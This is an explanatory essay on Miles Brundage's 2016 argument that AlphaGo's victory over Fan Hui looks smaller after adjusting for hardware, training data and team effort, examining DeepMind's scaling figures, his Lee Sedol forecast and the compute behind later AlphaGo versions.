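# Miles Brundage's 2016 argument that hardware and effort made AlphaGo less surprising

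## AlphaGo's first victory and what Brundage claimed about it

AlphaGo is a computer program that Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, developed to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, by five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a head start. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, and several Go players and AI researchers said it had come years earlier than they expected. A month later Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, published a blog post called "AlphaGo and AI Progress". He argued that the jump in performance looks smaller after accounting for the hardware, the training data and the team behind the program. His argument bears on a general problem in forecasting AI, which is how to tell how much of a new system's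 large improvement over its predecessors comes from better ideas and how much comes from more resources.

### Go, its ranks and Elo ratings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Go players are ranked by strength. Beginners start at a high kyu number and work down to 1 kyu, then climb the amateur dan grades from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, which begins roughly where the amateur scale ends. Fan Hui was a professional 2 dan, far above ordinary club players but well below the best in the world. When players of unequal rank meet, the weaker one may take handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game.

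An Elo rating expresses strength as a single number, and the gap between two players gives the share of games that the stronger one should win. If the gap is D points, that share is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and 1 divided by 1.32 is about 0.76, or roughly three wins in four. DeepMind's own account of AlphaGo, by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, equates one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server, with about 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning. (The formula printed there uses the natural exponential, which would give only 64%. The 79% comes out in base 10.)

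### How AlphaGo chose a move

A program cannot play Go by working through every continuation. Silver and colleagues estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and that a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That gives roughly 10^360 possible games of Go, compared with about 10^123 of chess. Chess programs look only a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position they reach, but nobody had found a comparably good way to score positions in Go.

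From 2006 onwards the best programs got round this with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program plays out many games from the current position to the end, choosing moves fast and partly at random, and records how often each line leads to a win. It spends more of these playouts on moves that have done well so far, but gives neglected moves a bonus so that it doesn't settle too early. More playouts give it a larger tree of examined positions and more reliable win rates. According to a history of computer Go by Diamond and Manning (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, faster processors had done little for Go programs before 2006 because the algorithms of the day did not scale. With MCTS, more computing power meant stronger play, which matters a good deal for Brundage's argument.

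AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. Its policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which lets the search concentrate on a few plausible candidates. Its value network estimates which side is winning, so the search no longer depends on playouts alone.

DeepMind trained the networks in stages. The policy network first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games between strong players on KGS. It was right 57% of the time on positions held back from training, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the training procedure reinforced the choices that led to wins, until the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. DeepMind then had this stronger network play itself some 30 million times, took one position from each game,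 and trained the value network to predict the winner. The researchers had first tried training the value network on complete human games, but it memorised the outcomes.

During a game, each of AlphaGo's simulations starts at the current position and moves down the search tree, picking the move with the highest Q + u at every step. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already visited it. The search therefore tries high-probability moves early, but the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, and the choice depends increasingly on Q. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position twice, once with the value network and once with a single fast playout to the end of the game. It averages the two scores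 equally and uses the result to update Q for each move along the path. When the search is over, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

Silver and colleagues report that the policy network trained only to imitate people worked better inside the search than the one improved through self-play, although the self-play network was the stronger player on its own. They suspect this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. The program that played Fan Hui therefore drew its candidate moves from a network trained entirely on human games, and self-play contributed through the value network.

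AlphaGo could run on a single computer or across a cluster. The distributed version, which played Fan Hui, used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

### The match and its reception

The match took place in secret in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed it, had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what the job was. Fan Hui played on a real board, and the DeepMind researcher Aja Huang placed the program's stones. Each day they played a formal game, with an hour of thinking time per side plus three 30-second overtime periods, and an informal game with only the overtime periods. Fan Hui chose these conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

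AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points according to Silver and colleagues (1.5 in Manning's report) and the other four by resignation. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, on the first and last days. Manning's commentary, published by Diamond and Manning, suggests the formal games were closer than the 5–0 score. In the third, AlphaGo gave away a large corner for too little in return, and Fan Hui had a move that should have won him the game. He overreached instead, and was so upset afterwards that he went for a walk.

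Fan Hui thought he would have done better with more time, yet both his wins came in the faster games. This may be because shorter games also cut AlphaGo's search time, but ten games are far too few to tell. DeepMind rated Fan Hui at 2,908 and distributed AlphaGo at 3,140, a gap that implies AlphaGo would win 79% of games. It won eight of the ten, but this doesn't independently confirm the ratings, because DeepMind included all ten games when calculating them.

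The news stayed private until the *Nature* paper was ready. The victory looked sudden partly because AlphaGo was so much stronger than every other program. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against its rivals and rated about 960 points above Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs. The other, Zen, lost a match 3–1 to the German amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut that same October. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, had this gap in mind when he spoke to the press. Brundage quotes him as calling the victory a "large, sudden jump in strength". The version of the interview in the Taipei Times (2016) has "leap" instead of "jump", and in it Diamond goes on to compare AlphaGo with earlier programs.

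The victory also surprised people because it came earlier than expected. Diamond had expected to wait at least five to ten years before a program could beat the top human players, according to his statement on the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* page. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that the field "did not expect this to happen so soon". Others whom Conn interviewed compared the result with Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Stuart Russell of Berkeley found AlphaGo's win very impressive but hesitated to rank it with Deep Blue's, because Fan Hui was not the world's best player. Bart Selman thought it a bigger advance than Deep Blue in technique but a smaller one in playing strength. Press coverage tended not to distinguish between how large, how early and how important the result was.

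### What Brundage wrote

Brundage was in his late twenties and had a background in policy, not computer Go. He had worked on energy policy in Washington before starting a doctorate in Arizona State's programme on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. Beckstead's notes, *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (2014), list him as a student there, and ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017) shows him still finishing the degree a year after the post. He had also just written a workshop paper, "Modeling Progress in AI", on how to measure and extrapolate the field's progress. For AlphaGo, he relied mainly on the figures in the *Nature* paper, along with public remarks by DeepMind's staff.

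Brundage published the post on 28 February 2016. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, republished it on 8 March, the day before AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players.

Brundage calls AlphaGo's victory "an impressive achievement" but says that the wider context should lead readers to "at least slightly decrease" their estimate of how large, sudden and significant it was in isolation. He wanted people to be less surprised by this one event, but also to take it as evidence that deep reinforcement learning (the training of neural networks by trial and error) improves with more hardware and data, and that hard problems get solved when many experts work on them. Someone who accepted all of this might well expect faster progress in AI than before.

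Brundage later makes the stronger claim that the achievement "wasn't sudden or shocking", though it impresses him. His evidence doesn't support that claim, and elsewhere in the post he allows that AlphaGo may have arrived a few years ahead of schedule. He actually defends the weaker claim he opens with.

Readers can take three separate claims from the post: that AlphaGo's algorithms were less of an advance than its results suggested, that people could have seen the victory coming, and that AlphaGo lay on an adjusted trend, the progress one would expect after allowing for changes in hardware, data and effort. An example with invented numbers shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a new program rates 1,000 Elo points above its predecessors, and extra hardware accounts for 600 of them. The advance in algorithms is then less than half of what it seemed. But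 if better algorithms had been adding only 50 points a year, the remaining 400 would still be a discontinuity, a jump well above what the earlier trend would have produced by that date. People could have foreseen the full 1,000 only if they could have known that somebody was about to buy the hardware.

The usual comparison set AlphaGo on a large cluster against older programs on small ones. Brundage argues that on equal hardware there would have been "probably some" gain from AlphaGo's algorithms, but certainly less than that comparison implied. He gives the human games in the training data and the size of DeepMind's team, which he puts at 15 to 20 people, as further reasons for caution. Nobody had run the older programs on comparable machines, so he acknowledges that he could not say how much smaller the gain was.

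Brundage also makes one error in AlphaGo's favour when he writes that it outperformed all existing systems "even without MCTS". In the test that fits this description, Silver and colleagues had removed the playouts but kept the tree search, and the program had a rating of 2,177, ahead of Crazy Stone at 1,929. With no search at all, the policy network had a rating of 1,517 and won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The networks were a real advance, but they needed the search, and hence computation during the game, to beat the best existing programs.

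Brundage disputes that experts had agreed the milestone was ten or more years away, and points to people who had expected it sooner. He argues that "some improvement" beyond the old trend was predictable once significant new effort, data and hardware went into the problem, but he does not claim that anyone could have predicted the date or the size of the jump.

Brundage takes no position on whether AlphaGo departed from the adjusted trend. He says the answer "isn't obvious" because hardly anyone was modelling such trends rigorously. Without forecasts of how well a Go program should play at a given level of hardware, data and effort, there was nothing to compare AlphaGo's performance with.

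## Adjusting the result for hardware, data and effort

### A state of the art for each level of resources

The post's method comes from *Modeling Progress in AI*, a workshop paper Brundage had written two months earlier. In it, Brundage (2015) points out that the state of the art in machine vision depends on whether the algorithm runs on an ordinary home computer or on the world's largest cluster. He proposed that researchers track several "states of the art" and record the hardware, data and human input behind each. Under this approach, a Go program that beats the desktop record by running on a cluster sets a cluster record, but its algorithm isn't necessarily better.

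Brundage's scheme accounts for human work in two ways. The first is a discount for tuning, because the more work it took to fit a program to its task, the less progress the result represents. His example of a result that needed little tuning was DQN, the DeepMind program that learned a wide range of Atari video games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or telling it what to look for on the screen. The second is research effort, which drives progress. He suggested measuring it in research years, weighted by quality.

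Brundage also wrote that faster machines let the same algorithm perform better and let researchers try more algorithms, while better software lets a program use more machines. He cited Katja Grace's 2013 finding, from several domains, that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to performance as better hardware. By those figures, hardware would account for half to two-thirds of the combined gain.

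He later worked with five co-authors on a more formal version, *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin et al., 2018), which plots performance against the resources a system needs. A new system counts as an advance if it extends the Pareto frontier, the set of systems for which no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

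Adjusting for computation can change whether a forecast counts as correct. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) checked his prediction that the best median score on Atari games would reach 300–500% of a professional tester's by the end of 2017. Ape-X reached 434%, so he marked the prediction true. But Ape-X used far more computation than earlier systems, and the best score he knew of on comparable resources was 223%, below the predicted range.

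### What AlphaGo gained from more processors

AlphaGo runs its tree search and playouts on CPUs, the general-purpose chips in any computer, and its neural networks on GPUs, which were designed for graphics but are good at doing many calculations in parallel. Silver and colleagues tested how playing strength changed with the number of each, at two seconds per move. The last column below divides each gain in Elo rating by the number of doublings in the GPU count, using the formula (E₂ − E₁) / log₂(G₂/G₁), where E is the Elo rating and G is the number of GPUs.

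| Version | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Gain per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | – |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 112 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 40 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 16 |
| Distributed | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 176 |
| Distributed (played Fan Hui) | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 94 |
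| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 42 |

Brundage's figures for the "massive cluster ultimately used", 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, are for the largest version of AlphaGo. The version that played Fan Hui ran on a cluster about two-thirds that size. The error makes little difference, because the two versions are only 28 Elo points apart.

Brundage also noted that hardware alone had taken a single program from amateur to professional level, which suggested to him that human players span a fairly narrow range of possible skill. He thought that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman level.

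The table covers 987 points over 8.1 doublings, an average of 121 points per doubling, but the second GPU alone added 557 points, or 56% of the total. After that, the average falls to about 60 points per doubling, or 200 for a tenfold increase, which is ordinary for a game-playing program. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that ten times more computing power went with about 246 extra Elo points across Go programs and 242 across chess programs. The team behind Deep Blue had planned on 200.

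The two-GPU version won 95% of its games against the one-GPU version, so the first step, from one GPU to two, was not a statistical accident. A likely explanation is that a single GPU couldn't keep up with the search. The standard eight-GPU version ran AlphaGo's policy network on two GPUs and its value network on six. With one GPU, both networks had to share it while evaluating positions queued by 40 parallel search threads.

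The number of search threads also affected AlphaGo's rating. With 48 CPUs and eight GPUs but only one thread, its rating was 2,203, barely more than with a single GPU. Using 40 threads on the same processors added 687 points. The smallest cluster had eight times as many GPUs as the single machine but only 12 threads, and it won 52% of its games against the single machine. The processors helped only as far as the search software could use them, and DeepMind had built that software.

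### The comparison with earlier programs

Brundage compared AlphaGo with Crazy Stone, Zen and Facebook's Go program, darkfmcts3. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes darkfmcts3, which, like AlphaGo, combined a neural network that predicts human moves with Monte Carlo tree search. The program didn't take part in DeepMind's tournament, so it has no comparable Elo rating, only a rank on the KGS server.

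| Program | Processors | Time per move | Elo | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 5 s | 1,929 | 6 dan |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 5 s | 1,888 | 6 dan |
| darkfmcts3 | 1 Xeon processor, 44 GPUs | 13 s | – | 5 dan |
| AlphaGo, one GPU | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2 s | 2,181 | – |
| AlphaGo, eight GPUs | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 5 s | 2,890 | – |

Brundage understates the gap when he says the one-GPU AlphaGo would be "only slightly higher" than Crazy Stone and Zen. AlphaGo is 252 points above Crazy Stone, so it should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−252/400)), or 81%, of their games. It is 293 points above Zen and should win 84% of those games. Each gap is a little more than one amateur dan and looks slight only on a bar chart that runs to 3,500 points.

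The thinking times didn't match either. Crazy Stone and Zen had five seconds per move, and the one-GPU AlphaGo had two. If 2.5 times the thinking time helps as much as 2.5 times the hardware, the figure from Thompson and colleagues implies roughly another 100 points for AlphaGo, which would raise its expected share against Crazy Stone to about 88%. This correction is rough. DeepMind lists the eight-GPU version at 2,890 in both the two-second and the five-second tests, so its ratings don't show how much the extra time helped. In the scaling study, AlphaGo also played only other versions of itself, and a lead measured that way may not fully carry over to games against a different program.

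Brundage had a stronger case with Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached about 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. A rank one dan above Zen's earlier one would put its rating near 2,118, only 63 points below the one-GPU AlphaGo. But Zen19X reportedly improved because of neural networks, so it is evidence that other teams were catching up by similar methods, not that the older methods needed only better hardware.

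### How much of the gap was hardware

Distributed AlphaGo was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. The share of this gap due to hardware depends on which version of AlphaGo is the baseline. Extra processors added 959 points (79% of the gap) to the one-GPU version's rating and 250 points (21%) to the eight-GPU version's. Brundage's argument is therefore strong if the baseline is the one-GPU version, but weak if it is the eight-GPU version.

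The comparison could reasonably start with the one-GPU version of AlphaGo. Crazy Stone and Zen used no GPUs, and even the smallest AlphaGo in the table had more CPUs than either. Someone who could afford only an ordinary computer would also care more about this version than about one that ran on a cluster.

But the one-GPU test puts a neural-network program at a disadvantage, because DeepMind took a program it normally ran on eight GPUs and removed seven of them. A team with only one GPU would presumably have used smaller networks or dropped one of the networks. AlphaGo without its value network had a rating of 2,416 on the full machine, higher than the complete program's rating on one GPU. Adding just a second GPU also changes the result a lot, raising AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone from 252 points to 809, which means winning 99% of their games.

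DeepMind also ran each of the older programs on a machine identical to single-machine AlphaGo's, in the best configuration the program supported. Crazy Stone and Zen didn't use the GPUs because their algorithms couldn't benefit from them. When DeepMind removed both of AlphaGo's neural networks, its rating on 48 CPUs dropped to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's. Restoring the policy network raised it to 2,416, and restoring the value network as well raised it to 2,890. So Crazy Stone still held the record for computers without GPUs, and AlphaGo's advance was to use GPUs to play better, which depended as much on the algorithm as on the hardware.

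Brundage wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen19X run on a cluster like AlphaGo's. Such a test was within reach. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* says that an individual could now hire a thousand processors for two hours, and that the kind of tree search these programs used is easy to run in parallel. Its chart of computer Go's progress also supports his complaint about uneven comparisons, since it includes programs running on two-core laptops alongside AlphaGo running on a cluster.

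Without the experiment, the relationship that Thompson and colleagues found gives a rough estimate of the outcome. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,202 is a 38-fold increase, which would add about 390 points. Crazy Stone would reach roughly 2,320 and still lose to distributed AlphaGo about 99 times in 100. It would need more than 80,000 times its original computing power to close the whole gap. If anything, this estimate overstates Crazy Stone's improvement, because the 246-point figure comes from comparing different programs, and the ones with more hardware often had better algorithms too.

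Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, is a better test of what GPUs can do without DeepMind's algorithms. It had 44 GPUs and more than six times as long to think as AlphaGo had in the scaling study, yet it ranked a grade below Crazy Stone and Zen on KGS. It had much less CPU power than AlphaGo but ran a similar number of playouts. Tian and Zhu report 75,000 per move, and AlphaGo's 40 threads, at about 1,000 playouts a second each, would run roughly 80,000 in two seconds. But darkfmcts3 had no value network, and it used its policy network only to shortlist three to five moves, whereas AlphaGo used the probabilities throughout the search. Ranks on a public server are an imprecise measure, but a gap of several dan on similar numbers of playouts is hard to attribute to hardware.

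The paper's abstract makes a related claim about the algorithms, that the networks play at the level of the best tree search programs "without any lookahead search". The policy network that had been improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. A policy network needs about three milliseconds to choose a move. But Pachi was rated only 1,298, far below Crazy Stone. The abstract's claim therefore holds for open-source programs but not for the best commercial ones, and it does not support Brundage's stronger wording.

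### Training data and training compute

Brundage thought the human games from KGS might explain some of AlphaGo's strength, but acknowledged that he hadn't checked what other programs had trained on. Tian and Zhu at Facebook had much the same material, a public set of about 170,000 KGS games, while DeepMind used 160,000. The Facebook network predicted the next human move 57.1% of the time on games held back from training. DeepMind kept the policy network in the match version of AlphaGo small for speed, and it predicted 55.4% of moves. The strongest earlier programs also used move predictors that had learned from human games, though simpler ones. The data therefore can't explain AlphaGo's lead over its rivals. Brundage left open whether AlphaGo could have done without human games, and DeepMind later answered that question with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them.

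Brundage adjusts for playing compute, the computation used to choose moves during a game, but not for training compute, the computation used beforehand to train the networks. Including training compute would have helped his case. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for about three weeks to train the first policy network, for a day to improve it through self-play and for a week to train the value network. That comes to about 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the self-play games that supplied the value network's training positions. Tian and Zhu trained each network on four GPUs for around two weeks, or about 56 GPU-days.

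Go programmers noticed this at once. On the day of the announcement, Coulom (2016), in *Game Over*, a thread on the computer Go mailing list, called the value network the paper's most original idea. Coulom had written Crazy Stone and had taught Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers. Hideki Kato replied that he had once imagined such a network but hadn't believed anyone could train it in practice, and he marvelled at the computing power of the cloud. The two reactions are compatible, because the value network was a new idea that needed a great deal of computation to work.

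### Effort

Brundage last adjusts for team size. He put DeepMind's team at 15 people, based on a remark by David Silver, who led the work with Huang, or 20, based on the paper's author list. According to the paper, 17 of the 20 helped to design the search, the networks or the tests. He put Facebook's team at one or two. He thought the closest comparisons were large corporate projects such as Deep Blue, and that a big team of experts should be expected to make progress.

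Brundage also questioned how general AlphaGo's methods were. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had argued that they were general-purpose, unlike those of Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its rules for judging positions by hand. Brundage replied that Silver and Huang knew a lot about computer Go and that this knowledge had shaped AlphaGo's design. AlphaGo's search also relied on some hand-made features. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied DQN to Go and got the same result.

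One of DeepMind's tests gives an idea of how much the hand-made features mattered. Besides the stones and the recent moves, AlphaGo's policy network received Go-specific information, such as how close each group of stones was to capture. A policy network without this information won 34% of its games against the standard one when both worked inside AlphaGo's search. That is a loss of about 115 rating points, compared with the 1,433 that the two networks together added. But the test covers only the policy network's inputs. The researchers also used their knowledge of Go to make decisions that no such test can remove, such as the decision to have a value network.

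The post treats all of this as a single adjustment for effort, although the 2015 paper had kept tuning and research effort separate. Go-specific tuning is a good reason to doubt that AlphaGo's methods would transfer easily to other problems. The team's size doesn't add to that doubt or make the algorithms weaker, because an algorithm plays equally well whether one student or 20 researchers invented it. But the team's size can help explain why the advance came in 2015 and not several years later.

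## What later versions of AlphaGo showed about hardware

### The projection for the Lee Sedol match

Brundage's post includes one numerical projection, for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which was due to start ten days later. He took DeepMind's ratings for AlphaGo on different numbers of GPUs, all at two seconds per move, and extended the trend to the rough equivalent of five minutes per move, treating extra time as extra hardware. This gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly the same as Lee's. He warned that this assumed constant returns to hardware at higher levels of play, but added that naive models often beat no model.

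Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or about 7.2 doublings (log₂ 150). AlphaGo's rating on the largest cluster was 3,168, so its projected rating is 3,168 + 7.2s, where s is the gain per doubling. DeepMind's figures support several values of s. The last column below gives AlphaGo's expected share of wins against a player rated 3,500.

| Part of DeepMind's data used | Gain per doubling | Projected Elo | Expected share against Lee |
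|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, 1 to 280 GPUs | 121 | 4,040 | 96% |
| 2 to 280 GPUs | 60 | 3,600 | 64% |
| Last step only, 176 to 280 GPUs | 42 | 3,470 | 46% |

A result of 3,500 implies about 46 points per doubling, close to the last step, so Brundage didn't exaggerate the returns to hardware. But the same data are consistent with AlphaGo being anything from a slight underdog to an overwhelming favourite. Five minutes per move was also generous, because each player had two hours of main time, or 96 seconds per move if each side makes 75 moves. Even if AlphaGo kept searching during Lee's turns, it would have had only about three minutes per move, which lowers the projection by about 30 points.

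In a Facebook comment on 1 March, Brundage made a forecast based on his view. He gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match and gave a 90% chance that the winner, whichever side it was, would win 4–1 or 5–0. The second prediction was bolder. All five games were to be played regardless of the score, so if each game were a coin toss, the chance of such a lopsided result would be 12/32, or 37.5%. For that chance to reach 90%, one side would have to win about 89% of individual games, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points. Brundage evidently expected a mismatch but wasn't sure which side would win. This fits his view that human players span a narrow range of skill, because a fast-improving program would then be unlikely to be at exactly Lee's level when they played.

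AlphaGo won four games to one (Fast Company, 2026), so both forecasts came true. In January 2017 Brundage judged that his reasoning had been "essentially correct" but that he didn't deserve much credit, because many others had also expected AlphaGo to win and he hadn't been very confident. DeepMind had publicly been more cautious than Brundage. In an interview the morning after the first game, Hassabis said the team had been telling people the odds were 50–50 (Byford, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*).

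The Seoul result is weak evidence for the projection, which concerned the October program with more time to think, because DeepMind brought a different program to Seoul. A chart in the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* labels the October program version 13 and the Seoul program version 18. Brundage had expected such changes, and wrote that DeepMind was working on every part of AlphaGo, with Fan Hui's help, rather than relying on hardware alone.

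### Stronger play on less hardware

Statements at the time suggested that AlphaGo's improvement between October and March did not come mainly from DeepMind using a bigger cluster. Improvement from a bigger cluster would have supported the hardware explanation. According to NVIDIA's *Google AI Algorithm Masters Ancient Game of Go*, the team planned to use the same setup in South Korea as against Fan Hui. Wikipedia's article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* gives about the same computing power for both matches.

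Hassabis also played down the cluster's importance. Evan Estola, commenting on Lemire's *Artificial intelligence is mostly a matter of engineering?*, quoted Hassabis as writing, "Distributed version is only ~75% win rate against single machine version!" The *Nature* paper reports a similar figure, 77%. Estola was struck by how quickly the benefit of adding hardware had shrunk.

DeepMind gave fuller figures in October 2017, when it introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). The paper compared four versions of the program at five seconds per move. AlphaGo Fan played Fan Hui, and AlphaGo Lee played Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won 60 straight online games against professionals around the start of 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. All but AlphaGo Fan ran on TPUs, chips that Google designed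 for neural networks. The table converts TPUs to GPUs at the rates that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use. They count a first-generation TPU as about 12 GPUs and a second-generation one as about 36. The range for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero covers both generations.

| Version | Playing hardware | Rough equivalent in GPUs | Elo | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs, many machines | 176 | 3,144 | Yes |
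| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs, many machines | 576 | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs, one machine | 48–144 | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs, one machine | 48–144 | 5,185 | No |

By this conversion, AlphaGo Lee had about 3.3 times the neural-network hardware of AlphaGo Fan, so "about the same computing power" may understate the difference. The conversion is crude, however, and leaves out AlphaGo Fan's 1,202 CPUs. A 3.3-fold increase is 1.7 doublings, which would add about 100 points at 60 points per doubling, but AlphaGo Lee's rating was 595 points higher than AlphaGo Fan's. Its rating at five seconds per move was also well above the 3,500 that Brundage had projected for the older program at five minutes per move.

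The step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master is even harder to explain by playing hardware. The rating rose by 1,119 points while the hardware shrank to between a twelfth and a quarter of its former size. AlphaGo Zero gained another 327 points on the same single machine and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a 100-game match.

One experiment in the 2017 paper shows how much of this came from better network design. DeepMind trained several networks on the same set of self-play games and tested them with the same search. Replacing the older type of network with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new output, raised the rating by more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Together, the two changes added about as many points as AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone.

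These results count against the hardware AlphaGo played on as a general explanation of its strength. But a program's better play on one machine in 2017 doesn't change how much AlphaGo Fan gained from its cluster in 2015. DeepMind rated the single-machine version of October 2015 at 2,890, about level with Fan Hui's 2,908, so that version would have been unlikely to beat him 5–0.

### Doing without human games

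Brundage suspected that AlphaGo's strength depended partly on the human games it learned from. He wrote that if self-play later proved sufficient for comparable performance, people should raise their estimate of how scalable and general modern AI methods are.

AlphaGo Zero met that condition. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and received the positions of the stones without the hand-made features used in earlier versions. After three days of training it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

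During the Seoul match, Hassabis told Byford that DeepMind planned to drop the human games. He said that training would then take longer, perhaps a few months, and that the change wouldn't make the program stronger. But AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, ended up stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had started from them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because AlphaGo Master also kept the hand-made features and playouts that AlphaGo Zero dropped.

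Human games were therefore not necessary for training, but they had saved a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero replaced the 160,000 human games from KGS with 4.9 million games that it played against itself during its three-day run.

### The cost of training

The best reply on behalf of the hardware explanation is that a program can need little computation during a game because its developers used so much beforehand. Hassabis told Byford that AlphaGo "doesn't actually use that much hardware in play" but had needed a lot for training, and for tournaments between its many trial versions. He said DeepMind couldn't have done it in that time without Google's resources. Lemire similarly told Estola that the single-machine version seemed to need little hardware but used networks that had already benefited from enormous resources.

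The 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give the number of machines used for self-play, but it can be estimated from other figures in the paper. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so if a game lasted 200 moves, the 4.9 million games would have taken about 390 million seconds, or 4,500 days, on one machine. Finishing in three days would have required about 1,500 machines. That scale is plausible, since DeepMind later reported using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games for AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi.

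If each of those machines had four TPUs, the total is at least 216,000 GPU-days, about 150 times the roughly 1,450 used to train AlphaGo Fan's networks. The AlphaGo Fan figure omits self-play games, so the true ratio is lower, but it is probably still around a hundred. The total covers only the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The version in the table trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games.

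The extra training taught AlphaGo Zero much of what AlphaGo Fan had to work out during a game. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan with its full search on 176 GPUs. AlphaGo Fan's policy network alone had a rating of 1,517.

A new version can also benefit from the computing used to train earlier ones. Okun, who reported for American Go players on AlphaGo's May 2017 match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, described a new version that had learned from the self-play games of earlier ones. Counting only the computing used to train that version would leave out what DeepMind had used for its predecessors.

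### Counting both kinds of compute

In a 2018 paper co-written with Brundage, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to compare the versions of AlphaGo on a common scale. They plotted each version's Elo rating, computation and reliance on people, which they measured by the ratings of the players it had learned from. According to a footnote, computation includes both training and deployment, so the plot should in principle resolve the objection about hidden training computation.

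They found that AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were on the Pareto frontier. They excluded AlphaGo Fan because AlphaGo Zero performed better, used no human games and, by their count, needed less computation. That count is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million self-play games, which by the estimate above took far more computation than all of AlphaGo Fan's reported training. It could be right if it covers only the computers that updated AlphaGo Zero's network, not those that played the games. The 2017 paper lists 64 GPUs for updating the network, or 192 GPU-days over three days.

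AlphaGo Lee's place on the frontier is also doubtful. AlphaGo Zero has a higher rating and needed no human players, so AlphaGo Lee belongs there only if it used less computation. However, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues marked the computation for both AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master as only partly reported. Their method is the right one for Brundage's question, but DeepMind hadn't published the figures needed to apply it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also noted that, over time, DeepMind's work on these programs had mainly aimed for higher performance rather than lower resource use.

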